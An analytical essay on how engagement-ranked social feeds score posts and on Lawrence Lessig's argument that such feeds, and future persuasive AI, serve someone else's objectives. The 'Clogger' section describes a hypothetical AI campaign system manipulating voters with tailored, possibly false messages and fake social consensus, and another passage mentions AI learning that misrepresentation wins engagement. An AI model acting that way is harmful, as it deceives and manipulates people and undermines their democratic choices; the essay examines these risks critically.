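# Whose ends do engagement-maximising algorithms serve, and what do they show about persuasion by AI?

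## How a feed ranked for engagement works

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees, such as posts, videos or products. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). Earlier sites often showed everyone the same popular items or listed the newest posts first. YouTube said in 2021 that recommendations bring in more of its viewing than either channel subscriptions or search.

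Most of these systems rank items largely by the engagement they are likely to get, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares, viewing time and return visits. The company that runs the platform decides which behaviour counts and for how much. It usually keeps the code secret (Ammon News, *Amusing or addictive?*, 2026), so users cannot see the measure used to rank their feed.

People disagree about whose ends that quantity serves. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues that a feed is already a machine pursuing someone else's objective, and that AI built to persuade would be a stronger version of the same thing. Others reply that people choose their feeds, or that feeds have little influence on anyone.

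Engineers call the quantity they build or train a system to raise its objective. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. For example, a platform can use minutes watched as a proxy because it cannot directly record whether an evening of videos was worth the time.

### From thousands of posts to one list

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The researchers in that article doubt that the code helps outsiders much, but it does clearly show the sequence of steps that produces a feed. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes how it assembles the "For You" feed each time a person opens the app.

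The system first gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. Others are from accounts the person doesn't follow. A retrieval model finds these by turning the person's history and every available post into lists of numbers, then picking the posts whose numbers best match the person's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

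Next, a model estimates the probability that the viewer will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, click on it, follow its author, and so on. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, and it bases its estimates on the viewer's past engagement. The May notes list fifteen predicted actions, including unwelcome ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, the model by then made about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the viewer would spend looking at the post.

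The system then reduces all these predictions to one number per post:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The Σ means that the system multiplies each action's probability by its weight and adds up the results. Actions that the platform wants more of have positive weights. Muting, blocking and reporting have negative ones, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the formula uses the chance that one particular viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes and reports the post has already collected. In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, which some people misread to mean that one report cancels 468 likes. The chance that a viewer will report a post is normally tiny, so it needs a large weight to affect the ranking at all. The same reasoning partly explains why rarer forms of approval,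 such as copying a post's link, carry far more weight than likes.

X then multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and of a third by about 0.44, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. It also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. It sorts the few thousand candidates by adjusted score and keeps the top 50, of which 35 reach the feed. The extra 15 allow for posts removed in a final check for spam, violence and the like.

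In the last step, the platform logs what the person does and uses the log. In Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Der Algorithmus zieht dich digital aus* (2026), Anneke Buffone, who worked as a researcher at Meta for almost seven years, lists some of the signals that platforms can pick up: how long someone watches a video, when they break off, what they search for, even whether they start a comment and then delete it. These records update the person's history, which changes the next round of predictions, and they supply training data for later versions of the model. Training data generally affects a model's behaviour more than the algorithm does, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in its analysis of Twitter's ranking. But the log only covers what the system showed people, so it has no record of how they would have responded to the rest.

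### A worked example

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30. It has to choose which of two posts to put at the top of one person's feed, a calm article about a city's budget or a quarrel about the same budget. The numbers are invented, and each cell shows the predicted probability and then what it adds to the score.

| | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 15) | Share (weight 30) | Score |
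|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm article | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0.01 → 0.15 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Quarrel | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.06 → 0.90 | 0.02 → 0.60 | 1.55 |

The quarrel scores nearly three times as high as the article, even though the person is twice as likely to like the article. Well over half of the quarrel's score comes from a 6% chance of a comment, and the formula gives a grateful comment the same weight as a furious one.

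Now suppose the platform also surveys its users, asking whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict the answer. The model predicts a yes with probability 0.6 for the article and 0.2 for the quarrel. If the platform gives this prediction a weight of 5, it adds 3.0 to the article's score and 1.0 to the quarrel's. The totals become 3.55 and 2.55, so the article moves to the top, even though the posts and the person are the same as before. The article overtakes the quarrel once the survey weight exceeds 2.5.

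The survey term adds evidence of stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Likes, comments and viewing time are evidence of revealed preference, which is what an observer infers people want from what they do. Buffone gives the example of drivers passing a car accident. They generally look, because people instinctively attend to danger, but this doesn't mean they want to see more accidents. Relying only on what people look at can easily lead a recommender system to the wrong conclusion. How often real feeds depart from what users say they want is a contested empirical question.

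Few people answer surveys about their preferences, so the platform has to estimate everyone else's answers. This makes the survey term a proxy too, though arguably a closer one.

### Who sets the weights

A model can learn the probabilities, such as how likely a person is to comment, from billions of past responses, and engineers can check its predictions against what people did. They cannot check the weights this way, because how many likes a comment should be worth depends on what the platform is trying to achieve. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from its system and relies on its transformer to determine what is relevant, but people at the company still choose the weights in the formula.

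Facebook's experience shows how rough the choice of weights can be. In late 2017 its News Feed team had a little over a month to build a new ranking measure. According to an internal note from that December, which CNN Business obtained, the team wondered how rigorous research could settle "what weight should go on a like vs a comment" in so short a time. Facebook's spokeswoman told CNN that significant research went into the measure and that the company tested several versions before launch. Both accounts may well be true. A test can show how a set of weights affects comments or daily visits, but someone must still decide which of those results to prefer.

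### What the platforms have disclosed

YouTube has changed its objective several times and describes each change as fixing a faulty proxy. At first it treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. By 2011 the company had noticed that people clicked on videos that turned out not to be what the title promised, so in 2012 it added watch time. Views immediately dropped by 20%, but the company kept the change. Watch time was also flawed because people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings of viewers who did not respond, and the company holds back some real answers to test it.

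In its current guidance for creators, YouTube says its algorithm aims to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term viewer satisfaction. It lists survey responses among the signals, along with watch history, likes, shares and "not interested" clicks. It does not publish the weights, so the list shows little about how much satisfaction counts when it conflicts with viewing time. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had adopted two new internal metrics, "quality watch time" and total time on the site, the second of which simply measures engagement. The Mozilla Foundation, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers, argued that the platform still put engagement ahead of well-being.

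Facebook's weights became public through leaks. In January 2018 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family, and the company built a measure called "meaningful social interactions". Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported the point values from internal documents. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, also based on leaked documents, gives a range of 15 to 30 points for text comments.

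Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time they did spend would be more valuable. Documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed show a further motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. After the change, time on the platform did fall, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved in the company's tests. Staff also warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. Facebook had introduced its interactions measure, MSI, as a proxy for meaningful contact, but came to protect it as a goal in itself. In 2020 a team proposed removing a boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg was open to a test, according to the team leader's memo,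 but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Individual weights changed considerably in those years. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021) reported that from 2017 Facebook gave each emoji reaction, including the angry face, five points, compared with one for a like. By September 2020 the reactions were worth between zero and two points. The leaked figures are old and Facebook constantly adjusts its ranking, so they are evidence of how the company has set objectives but not a guide to its feed in 2026.

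Twitter, now X, released some of its ranking code in 2023, and a list of weights became public in which a reply counted 13.5 and a reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75 (Social Media Today). X published the code of a new system in January 2026 and added the weight of each signal in August, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the main weights: about 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, a quote or a share by direct message, 4 for following the author, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weight on a reply rises to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other.

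These values also change. Mick, a user who reads each release, found in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the start of December, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. X is also the most direct of the three companies about what it optimises. In its notes, X calls the weighted sum of predicted actions a "relevance score", with no separate measure of relevance to check it against. None of the fifteen actions in the May notes is a survey answer, although "not interested" is fairly close to a stated preference.

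### How engagement becomes revenue

Most large platforms charge users nothing and sell advertising. When more people visit, come back more often and stay longer, a platform can show more advertisements, and each visit also produces data that helps advertisers choose whom to reach. Hagey and Horwitz reported that News Feed accounted for most of the time Facebook's nearly three billion users spent on the platform, and that selling their attention, together with that of Instagram's users, brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020. In *Statement of Joan Donovan, PhD*, Donovan (2021) told a US Senate subcommittee that social media companies had come to judge themselves by three indicators: growth in active users, engagement and advertising revenue. She said their customers are often the advertisers, not the users.

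So engagement is a proxy for two things. Platforms present it to users as a sign of what those users value, and for the business it is a leading indicator of income.

The link between engagement and income is looser for any single post than for the platform as a whole. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside conspiracy theories and similar material, and YouTube says it loses revenue whenever someone watches such a video. It also says total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos. These claims come from an essay in which the company defends its own record, but the incentive is plausible. A company that earns money from people's visits over many years has some reason to give up a click today if the click makes them less likely to return. Hagey and Horwitz quote a Facebook employee who said in an internal training video about the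 2018 change, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

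## Lessig's argument that the objective belongs to someone else

In his 1999 book *Code*, Lawrence Lessig argued that the design of the internet controls what people can do there as much as law does. He later represented Frances Haugen, who leaked many of Facebook's internal documents, and in recent years he has extended the idea to AI. He has made this argument mostly in talks and interviews, and he leaves some of its steps loose. The fullest version comes from an interview with the journalist John Battelle in 2024, *Why Can't We Regulate the Internet Like We Regulate Real Space?*

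### Analog and digital AI

Lessig starts from the claim that artificial intelligence is much older than the computer. He calls institutions "analog AI" because people set them up with an objective, and they then observe the world and adjust their behaviour to achieve it. He says a democracy's objective is to promote the public good, and a corporation's is to maximise profit or shareholder value. According to Recall's *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I AI and Democracy, Lawrence Lessig* (2024), an automated summary of his Stanford lecture, Lessig draws here on *The Handover*, by the political theorist David Runciman. An essay on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes Runciman's view that AI is one more artificial "machine" for governing how people live, after states and corporations, and that it changes how those older machines work without replacing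 them.

A company counts as intelligent in this sense because it acts fairly consistently on a purpose, even as its staff come and go. It need not be conscious or understand anything. The definition fits companies better than democracies because profit is a single number that shareholders can check every quarter, whereas citizens disagree about what the public good is. Much of a democracy's work is choosing between their answers.

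Lessig then considers what happens when democracies and corporations want different things. He thinks that in the United States the corporations win most of the time, partly because they fund elections through super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. He says people naively assume that the democracy will win because the state can lock people up. In his example, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez argued against regulating TikTok while American companies still faced no privacy law. Lessig found her argument so unconvincing that he looked into political money, and he found that technology companies had given a great deal of it. The donations are weak evidence that money explains her position, since a legislator can sincerely hold that view.

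Later in the interview he narrows the claim, saying that companies cannot simply make the government do what they want but can stop it from doing almost anything. This version is easier to defend, because a bill in the United States has to get past the House, the Senate, the president and the courts, and an opponent needs to stop it at only one of them. In August 2024 Lessig wrote in The Nation that powerful technology interests were trying to kill SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, while claiming to support AI safety.

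Money probably helps to explain why governments fail to act, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed, and it is hard to say how often money decides the outcome. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that before the midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to the industry's super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. But by late October those super PACs were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). In Maine, the immediate obstacle to Lessig's own campaign against super PACs was a court rather than a company. Chicago Booth Review's *The Case That Could End Super PACs* (2026) reports that nearly 75% of the state's voters approved a $5,000 cap on contributions to such groups in 2024, but a federal judge then blocked it.

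Lessig argues that digital AI works the same way but is "orders of magnitude more efficient", and his main example is the social media feed. The company gives the software the objective of engagement to serve its own objective, profit. In an October 2023 interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, which AIPressRoom reposted as *Harvard professor Lawrence Lessig on why AI and TikTok...*, he said that people open a feed assuming it is neutral but get a system "using me for an end that is not my own end". He has kept to this view. The programme notes for On with Kara Swisher's *How to Knock Out Super PACs with Lawrence Lessig* (2026) list "how engagement-driven AI is tearing democracy apart" among the topics.

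Newspapers also choose what their readers see and sell advertising, but Lessig argues that an editor's choices reflect values and an understanding of the world. When an algorithm shows someone anti-vaccine material because it will hold their attention, nobody has made a judgement about vaccines. He cites a 2017 ProPublica report that revealed advertisers could target a Facebook category called "Jew haters". Facebook's software, not an employee, had generated the category.

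### Processed food and human weakness

Lessig compares the engagement industry to the processed food industry. He says people in the food industry are generally not trying to make anyone ill, but the most addictive products are the most harmful. He retells a story from the book *Salt, Sugar, Fat*, in which executives realise the harm their products do and try to turn Kraft into a healthy food company. Customers do not want the healthier products, Kraft's market share crashes, and the company gets rid of the executives. Lessig concludes that neither industry can solve the problem from within, because a firm that reforms alone loses business to those that don't.

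The comparison explains how well-meaning people can produce a harmful product. But the customers in the story turned the healthier food down, so a defender of the industry could say that they got what they preferred. To answer this, Lessig also needs to argue that what people choose under the pull of salt and sugar is a poor guide to what they want. In another talk, which MediaPost covered in *Harvard Firebrand Larry Lessig*, he compared social media to tobacco instead. That is a harsher accusation, because cigarette companies kept denying the harm after researchers had demonstrated it.

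Patel agreed that anger is an easy and effective way to hold people's attention, but doubted that it is the best one. He argued that Taylor Swift and Marvel films make people feel good and keep their audiences for longer. Lessig replied that Swift had spent a long time building her following, whereas platforms track engagement week by week. If Lessig is right, much of the trouble comes from measuring engagement over short periods, and a company that measured it over five years might rank its feed quite differently from one that measured it over five days.

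Lessig credits the other half of his account to Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. Harris thinks the moment when AI surpasses human weakness is more important than the one people usually ask about, when it surpasses human strength by becoming more intelligent than humans. Lessig illustrates this with doomscrolling, in which people keep reading a feed because they lack the discipline to stop. A system can pass this threshold even if it is worse than a person at everything else. It only needs to pull on one impulse harder than the person can resist at that moment, as a bag of crisps does for many people.

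The argument therefore does not depend on forecasting superintelligence. According to the published description of his 2024 TED talk, *How AI could hack democracy*, Lessig warns that we have already passed a point, short of superintelligence, that deserves far more attention. Harris's threshold is a good match for that point.

Self-control varies with the person, the hour and the temptation, however, so it is misleading to picture the threshold as a single line. If a feed keeps someone awake until one in the morning despite their resolve to go to bed, that is little evidence about whether it could change their vote. Lessig says that once AI overcomes our weakness "it controls us", and Harris told an audience at Harvard Law School that Facebook's algorithm "controls what we do". Evidence about viewing time cannot support claims that broad. Lessig also applies the threshold to institutions,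 saying that AI need only get past the weakness of a democracy. He seems to have in mind a government that is too easy to block, so this argument again depends on his claim about corporate power.

### The argument step by step

Lessig has never set the argument out formally. One can reconstruct it from these texts as follows.

1. The software behind a feed orders items so as to raise engagement. (Empirical)
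2. The company chose engagement because it brings in revenue. Users did not choose it, and many do not know about it. (Empirical)
3. What raises engagement often differs from what users want for themselves. (Empirical, once it is settled what counts as wanting)
4. The software is good enough at exploiting people's weaknesses to change what they do. (Empirical)
5. A system that steers people, without their knowledge, towards an end that someone else chose and that conflicts with their own uses them for an end that is not theirs. (Conceptual and moral)
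6. So feeds already use people for someone else's end. (Follows from 1 to 5)
7. AI that someone builds to persuade would steer people in the same way, by more effective means. (Empirical, and a prediction)
8. Governments will probably fail to restrain it, because corporations usually win when their objectives conflict with a democracy's. (Empirical)

Lessig concludes that AI built to persuade would be a stronger version of a machine that already uses people for someone else's ends, and that governments will probably not stop it.

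Six of the eight steps are empirical, so most of the argument depends on evidence that Lessig mentions only briefly. The large platforms' documents and published code support the claim that they rank largely for engagement, although some also use surveys. The claim that feeds depart from what users want is more contested, and much of the argument depends on it. If engagement closely tracked what people want, it would hardly matter that the company had chosen it as the objective. Most things people buy come from someone with a different objective. A baker works for money, and customers still get the bread they want.

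The claim about influence also matters, because if feeds depart from what people want but have little effect on what they do or think, then a company is trying to use its users and mostly failing. That may waste their time, but it gives little reason to expect that a more capable system would control them.

Lessig objects to the objective that feeds are given, not to AI as such. According to Recall, he told the Stanford students that ChatGPT's subscription model might align its incentives with its users better than advertising does. *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026) quotes his recent post "Against AI-shaming", in which he defends ordinary people who write with AI. He says important people have always had staff to write for them, so the powerless should get the same privilege. This is consistent with his view of feeds, because a person who asks a model to draft a letter has set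 the objective.

Lessig is more cautious about letting a machine decide what people want. In *Conversation Networks*, Roy, Lessig and Tang (2025) propose social media that would share excerpts from recorded group discussions, with AI helping to organise them. They say the AI should refuse tasks that call for subjective judgements about what other people feel or want. A ranked feed depends on a similar judgement, since its software estimates from a person's past clicks what they will respond to next.

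### What it means for a machine to pursue an end

Lessig often describes software as if it had a mind, saying that an AI tries things, wants results and learns to lie. Taken literally, these phrases imply beliefs and intentions, which few people would attribute to the software that ranks a feed.

The argument needs only an "as-if" sense of pursuing an end, with two conditions. First, the system's outputs change with the circumstances in ways that tend to raise some quantity. Second, the system has this tendency because people built or trained it that way, or because they kept the versions that raised the quantity and dropped the rest. A chess program that moves its queen out of danger is pursuing an end in this sense, though it does not fear losing the queen. A river reliably reaches the sea, but it fails the second condition because nobody chose its course to get it there.

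One can test for as-if pursuit by changing the quantity being maximised and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. In the earlier example of two posts about a city's budget, adding a survey term to the formula moved the calm article above the quarrel. Anyone who knew the weights could have predicted this without attributing any beliefs to the software.

In a feed, the arrangement as a whole pursues engagement in this sense. Training rewards X's model for accurate predictions, whether or not the viewer engages, and only the separate scoring formula favours engagement. When a company also tests changes and keeps those that raise engagement, its employees are part of the process too. In practice, this blurs Lessig's boundary between digital and analog AI.

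The as-if reading also helps make sense of Lessig's claim that AIs are "learning to lie". He told Battelle that researchers had found AI systems discovering that misrepresentation is more effective at getting people to engage. (The transcript was edited from AI-assisted output, and "engage" appears in brackets, so an editor probably supplied the word.) In as-if terms, false statements earned more reward during training, so the system came to produce more of them, which can happen without any intention to deceive. But software that only ranks posts makes no statements of its own. It can spread falsehoods that other people wrote, but only a system that generates text can produce new ones. Lessig moves between ranking systems and text generators without noting this difference.

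Some readers will deny that a feed can pursue an end even in the as-if sense, because they think only a being with beliefs and intentions can. On their view, a feed is a tool that the people who run the company use to pursue profit. Much of Lessig's argument would still hold, because users would still serve an end they did not choose. It would also be easier to say who is responsible.

However, treating the feed as merely the company's tool would weaken Lessig's argument, because what the feed selects would look more like the company's own editorial choice. He needs the contrast with a newspaper to argue that the law should not treat the output of machines just like human speech. The "Jew haters" category would also be harder to explain. Nobody intended it, but it wasn't a random accident, because it came from software that sorted users into groups for advertisers. The as-if reading explains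 such results, in which people choose the objective and the software arrives at means that nobody chose. It doesn't settle who is to blame. A system without intentions cannot be guilty of anything, so blame has to fall on the people who set the objective, or who kept it once they knew what it was doing.

### Clogger

In May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether organisations could use language models to make voters behave in particular ways. Altman said he was concerned about this. Lessig and the political scientist Archon Fung used the exchange as the starting point for an essay, which also appeared in Scientific American as *How AI Could Take Over Elections*. They imagine a machine called Clogger that runs a political campaign. Its only objective is to maximise its client's chance of winning.

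Fung and Lessig point out that platforms use AI to get people to spend more time on a site, whereas Clogger's purpose would be to change how they vote. Clogger's objective is new, but its structure is the one Lessig sees in feeds, where someone else chooses a number and a machine influences people in order to raise it.

Campaigns have aimed messages at narrow groups of voters since the early 2000s. Fung and Lessig think Clogger would improve on this in three ways. Its language model would write a different message for each person and could produce countless messages over a campaign, whereas advertisers place a fairly small number of advertisements. Clogger would also use reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which it sends messages, gets feedback on which ones work, and sends more like those. Finally, it would respond to each voter's replies and draw on what it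 had learned from everyone else, carrying on millions of changing conversations at once.

Clogger's messages would not have to be about politics. If it predicted that a voter would support the opponent, it might bury the opponent's messages under news about that voter's favourite sport. It might show an off-putting advertisement, such as one for incontinence products, at the same time as the opponent's messages. Or it might manipulate the voter's social media groups to suggest that friends and neighbours all supported its client. Because Clogger would be a black box, people could not find out which strategies it was using.

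Clogger's objective does not include accuracy, so a false message that won a vote would count as much as a true one. Language models sometimes make up facts, which is a defect for most uses but would not in itself make Clogger less successful. Fung and Lessig add that the machine would have no way of knowing what is true. Their argument does not need this stronger claim, which would be less plausible for a more capable model. Even a system that represented the facts very well could send false messages whenever they worked better.

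The essay does not address how Clogger would get the feedback that reinforcement learning needs. A campaign can often find out whether someone voted, but not for whom, because ballots are secret. Clogger would have to learn from proxies such as survey answers, donations or replies, so its designers would face the same problem with proxies as the platforms do. If it learned mainly from replies, it might become very good at getting them without getting any better at winning votes.

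Fung and Lessig expect competition to spread such machines. If one party used Clogger, the other would feel compelled to respond with its own machine, which they call Dogger. Consultants might see using one as a professional duty. The party with the more effective machine would then win. Speeches, advertisements, voting and counting would take place as usual, but Fung and Lessig say the election would no longer be democratic, because a machine with no political ideas would have won it.

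On their account, the winner's mandate would be empty because neither machine's objective includes policy. The new president could carry out the party's programme, but it might have had little to do with why people voted as they did. Or the president could do whatever the machine predicted would lead to re-election, and would then have no agenda beyond staying in power. In either case, the president could learn little from the result about what voters wanted.

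This conclusion is probably too strong. Voters have always backed candidates for reasons unrelated to policy, and campaigns chose messages because they worked long before language models existed. The argument is more convincing as a claim about degree. The winner of an election can learn something about what people want to the extent that they voted for reasons of their own. A machine like Clogger would reduce that extent, by an amount that depends on how well it works. If Clogger and Dogger were evenly matched, their effects might largely cancel out, and voters' own reasons could still decide the result.

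The essay suggests that each message might carry a notice saying how much Clogger predicts it will raise the recipient's chance of voting for the client, and gives 0.0002% as a made-up example. If 100 million people each received one such message, the expected gain would be 200 votes. If they each received a hundred, and the effects simply added up, the gain would be 20,000 votes, which could decide a close race in one state. So a machine could affect an election even if no voter ever felt much pressure. But the effects may not add up, since people tire of messages and the other side sends its own.

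Later writers have imagined similar machines with other tasks. The political scientist David Altman, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, describes an AI model with hidden funders that finds public anxiety about immigration and a slowing economy and turns it into a citizens' initiative for mass deportation. Besides persuading people, as Clogger does, it drafts the law they are asked to support. Lessig himself has turned mostly to defences. In *Protected Democracy* (2025), he argues for deliberation in settings like citizens' assemblies, where such systems would have less access to the people deciding.

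Fung and Lessig conclude that humans could lose collective control without any superhuman AI, if overeager campaigners had tools that could manipulate enough people. Campaigns already use some of the necessary tools. In *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders infer from campaign finance records that AI is fast becoming an essential tool of politics. They add that candidates say little about how they use it, which makes it hard for a voter to know what objective, if any, lies behind a particular message.

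## Two opposing cases: users choose their feeds, and influence is weak

Critics make two objections to Lessig's argument. Defenders of the platforms say that a feed does not work against its users, since people who return to it every day presumably get something out of it. Many misinformation researchers would grant that the platform chose the objective, but they doubt that feeds change people very much.

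### Engagement as a sign of value

In 2021 Nick Clegg, Facebook's vice-president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, defended ranked feeds in a long article, *You and the Algorithm* (reposted in full by SmartCompany). He complained that critics portray people as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". He compared a feed to a dinner that a couple make together. One partner shops and the other cooks, so both shape the meal. In the same way, he said, users choose their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm puts the posts in order.

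The comparison fits Facebook in 2021 better than it fits many feeds today. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes TikTok as "an almost purely algorithm-driven platform" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. X fills part of its main feed with posts from accounts that users don't follow. Users still affect what these feeds show them, but largely through their reactions to posts the platform has chosen.

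Mark Zuckerberg gave his own version of the defence in February 2026, when he testified in Los Angeles in the case of a young woman known as Kaley, who had accused Meta and Google of designing Instagram and YouTube to addict children. According to the Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), he called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. He said his basic assumption was that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". Nobody has to open Instagram, and anyone who tires of it can find a free rival on the same phone.

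He also told the jury that he did not care about the next quarter, because a platform that lasts has to give people a good experience. This answers Lessig's complaint that platforms measure engagement week by week. Clegg cites the 2018 change to the News Feed, which he says cut time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day and reduced the company's value by billions of dollars. The leaked documents show that staff also feared people would drift away, but the defence supposes that the market works through this fear.

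However, regret only pushes a platform to change if it makes people leave, and someone can regret an evening on an app and open it again the next morning. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether doing something more might be a sign of addiction. According to the Daily Journal, Zuckerberg conceded that it could be but did not think it was in this case. Lanier also showed the jury internal milestones that projected daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said he had dropped goals for time spent and told his teams to focus on usefulness.

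The jury found Meta and YouTube to blame for Kaley's depression and anxiety and awarded her $6 million, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). She says she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, so the verdict is poor evidence about the typical adult. Still, it shows that the assumption "people do more of what is valuable" can fail. Competition doesn't fix this, because if people return most to whichever feed is hardest to put down, rivals will compete to build that feed.

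Defenders also trust behaviour because it is harder to fake than a survey answer. A woman can say she wants more foreign news without giving anything up, but an hour she spends on one video is an hour she cannot spend on another. This argument is strongest for private behaviour. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review in Nature, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) note that people decide what to engage with publicly partly by imagining how others will see it. They cite an American study of Facebook in which false-news sites drew 7.0% of the clicks on links that people had publicly shared at least a hundred times, against 2.5% of clicks in representative data. Shares therefore partly reflect how people want to be seen, but Facebook's 2018 formula gave some of its largest weights to comments and reshares.

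### What people would accept to give up Facebook

Economists can measure what a free service is worth to people more directly by offering them money to stop using it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, found that the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018), in *How much is social media worth?*, ran auctions that paid winners to deactivate their Facebook accounts for up to a year. The average user wanted more than $1,000 for a year.

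A much larger study followed. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in thirteen countries in 2022. Each user saw one random offer, between $5 and $100, for deactivating their account for a month, and could take it or leave it. A random few of those who accepted later received the offer for real. Holding out could not raise the price, so users had no reason to bluff. The researchers then estimated how likely a user was to reject an offer of any given size, using a curve of this form:

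P(reject) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(offer)))

The median valuation is the offer that a user is equally likely to accept or reject. At that point a + b × ln(offer) = 0, so the offer is e^(−a/b). The median was about $31 across the thirteen countries and $49 in the United States. Facebook's revenue in the United States and Canada was then about $16 per user per month, so the typical American user valued the service at roughly three times that amount.

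In the study, people who spent more time on Facebook wanted more money to leave it, which directly supports the idea that engagement tracks value. But its main comparison complicates this. Since 2013 Facebook has kept advertisements out of the News Feed for a random 0.5% of its users. Users who did see advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook but valued it at $31.04, only slightly less than the $31.95 in the ad-free group.

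Time spent is therefore a fair guide to value when comparing one person with another. But when the company altered the feed, as engineers do when they tune a ranking formula, time spent fell without a measurable change in value. This evidence is thin, because the study could only reliably detect differences in value of about 10% or more, and a drop in proportion to the lost time would have been about that size. Still, the researchers prefer the payment measure to time spent, because more time or engagement can in theory go with either higher or lower welfare. Four of the seven worked for Meta, and a fifth used to. Their preference makes the study awkward to cite for the view that engagement is a good measure of what users get.

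The valuations have other limits as proof that feeds serve people. They cover the whole of Facebook, including friends, groups and event invitations, so a person could want $49 to leave and still prefer a different ranking formula. They also don't distinguish enjoyment from dependence, since a smoker would want payment for a month without cigarettes too. Some people may want payment mainly because their friends would still be on the platform without them. Some answers also didn't hold up when the researchers emailed real offers to 381 people, of whom 170 accepted and 113 stayed away for the month, though some of the emails may not have reached people. These figures make it hard to argue that Facebook is worthless to its users, but they don't show whether engagement is the right thing to maximise.

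### The charge of paternalism

Zuckerberg's defence is also moral. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that "people are smart" and know what is valuable in their lives. He added that if an outsider thinks an activity is bad but the person doing it finds it really valuable, the outsider is usually wrong. He was answering a question about AI friends and therapists, so he evidently applies the principle to chatbots as well as feeds. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the Los Angeles court that users don't like it when the company takes options away, according to Good Morning America.

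Replacing engagement as the goal of a feed is difficult because someone has to choose the new goal. Every's *Recommendation Algorithms Are a Necessary Evil (Sort Of)* (2023) describes two people whom YouTube led in opposite directions. Megan started with videos by mothers in Utah, moved on to dozens of hours of sermons and joined the Mormon church. Jake, a returned missionary, watched some of the same church videos until YouTube recommended a series called "I'm an Ex-Mormon", and he eventually left the church. Both said they felt "hopeful and free", and neither seems to regret it. A devout Mormon and a committed atheist would disagree about which recommendation did good, and a feed built to do good would have to side with one of them. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* that too much regulation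 of how platforms select content invites government control over information.

Zuckerberg's rule covers people who think that what they are doing is really valuable, so it doesn't apply to a man who watches videos for two hours and wishes he had gone to bed. Patel, who calls himself fairly libertarian on these matters, made roughly this point in the interview when he doubted that TikTok users would say they were happy with how long they spend there. Asking people what they endorse on reflection and ranking their feeds accordingly is hardly paternalistic, because it follows their judgment instead of overruling it.

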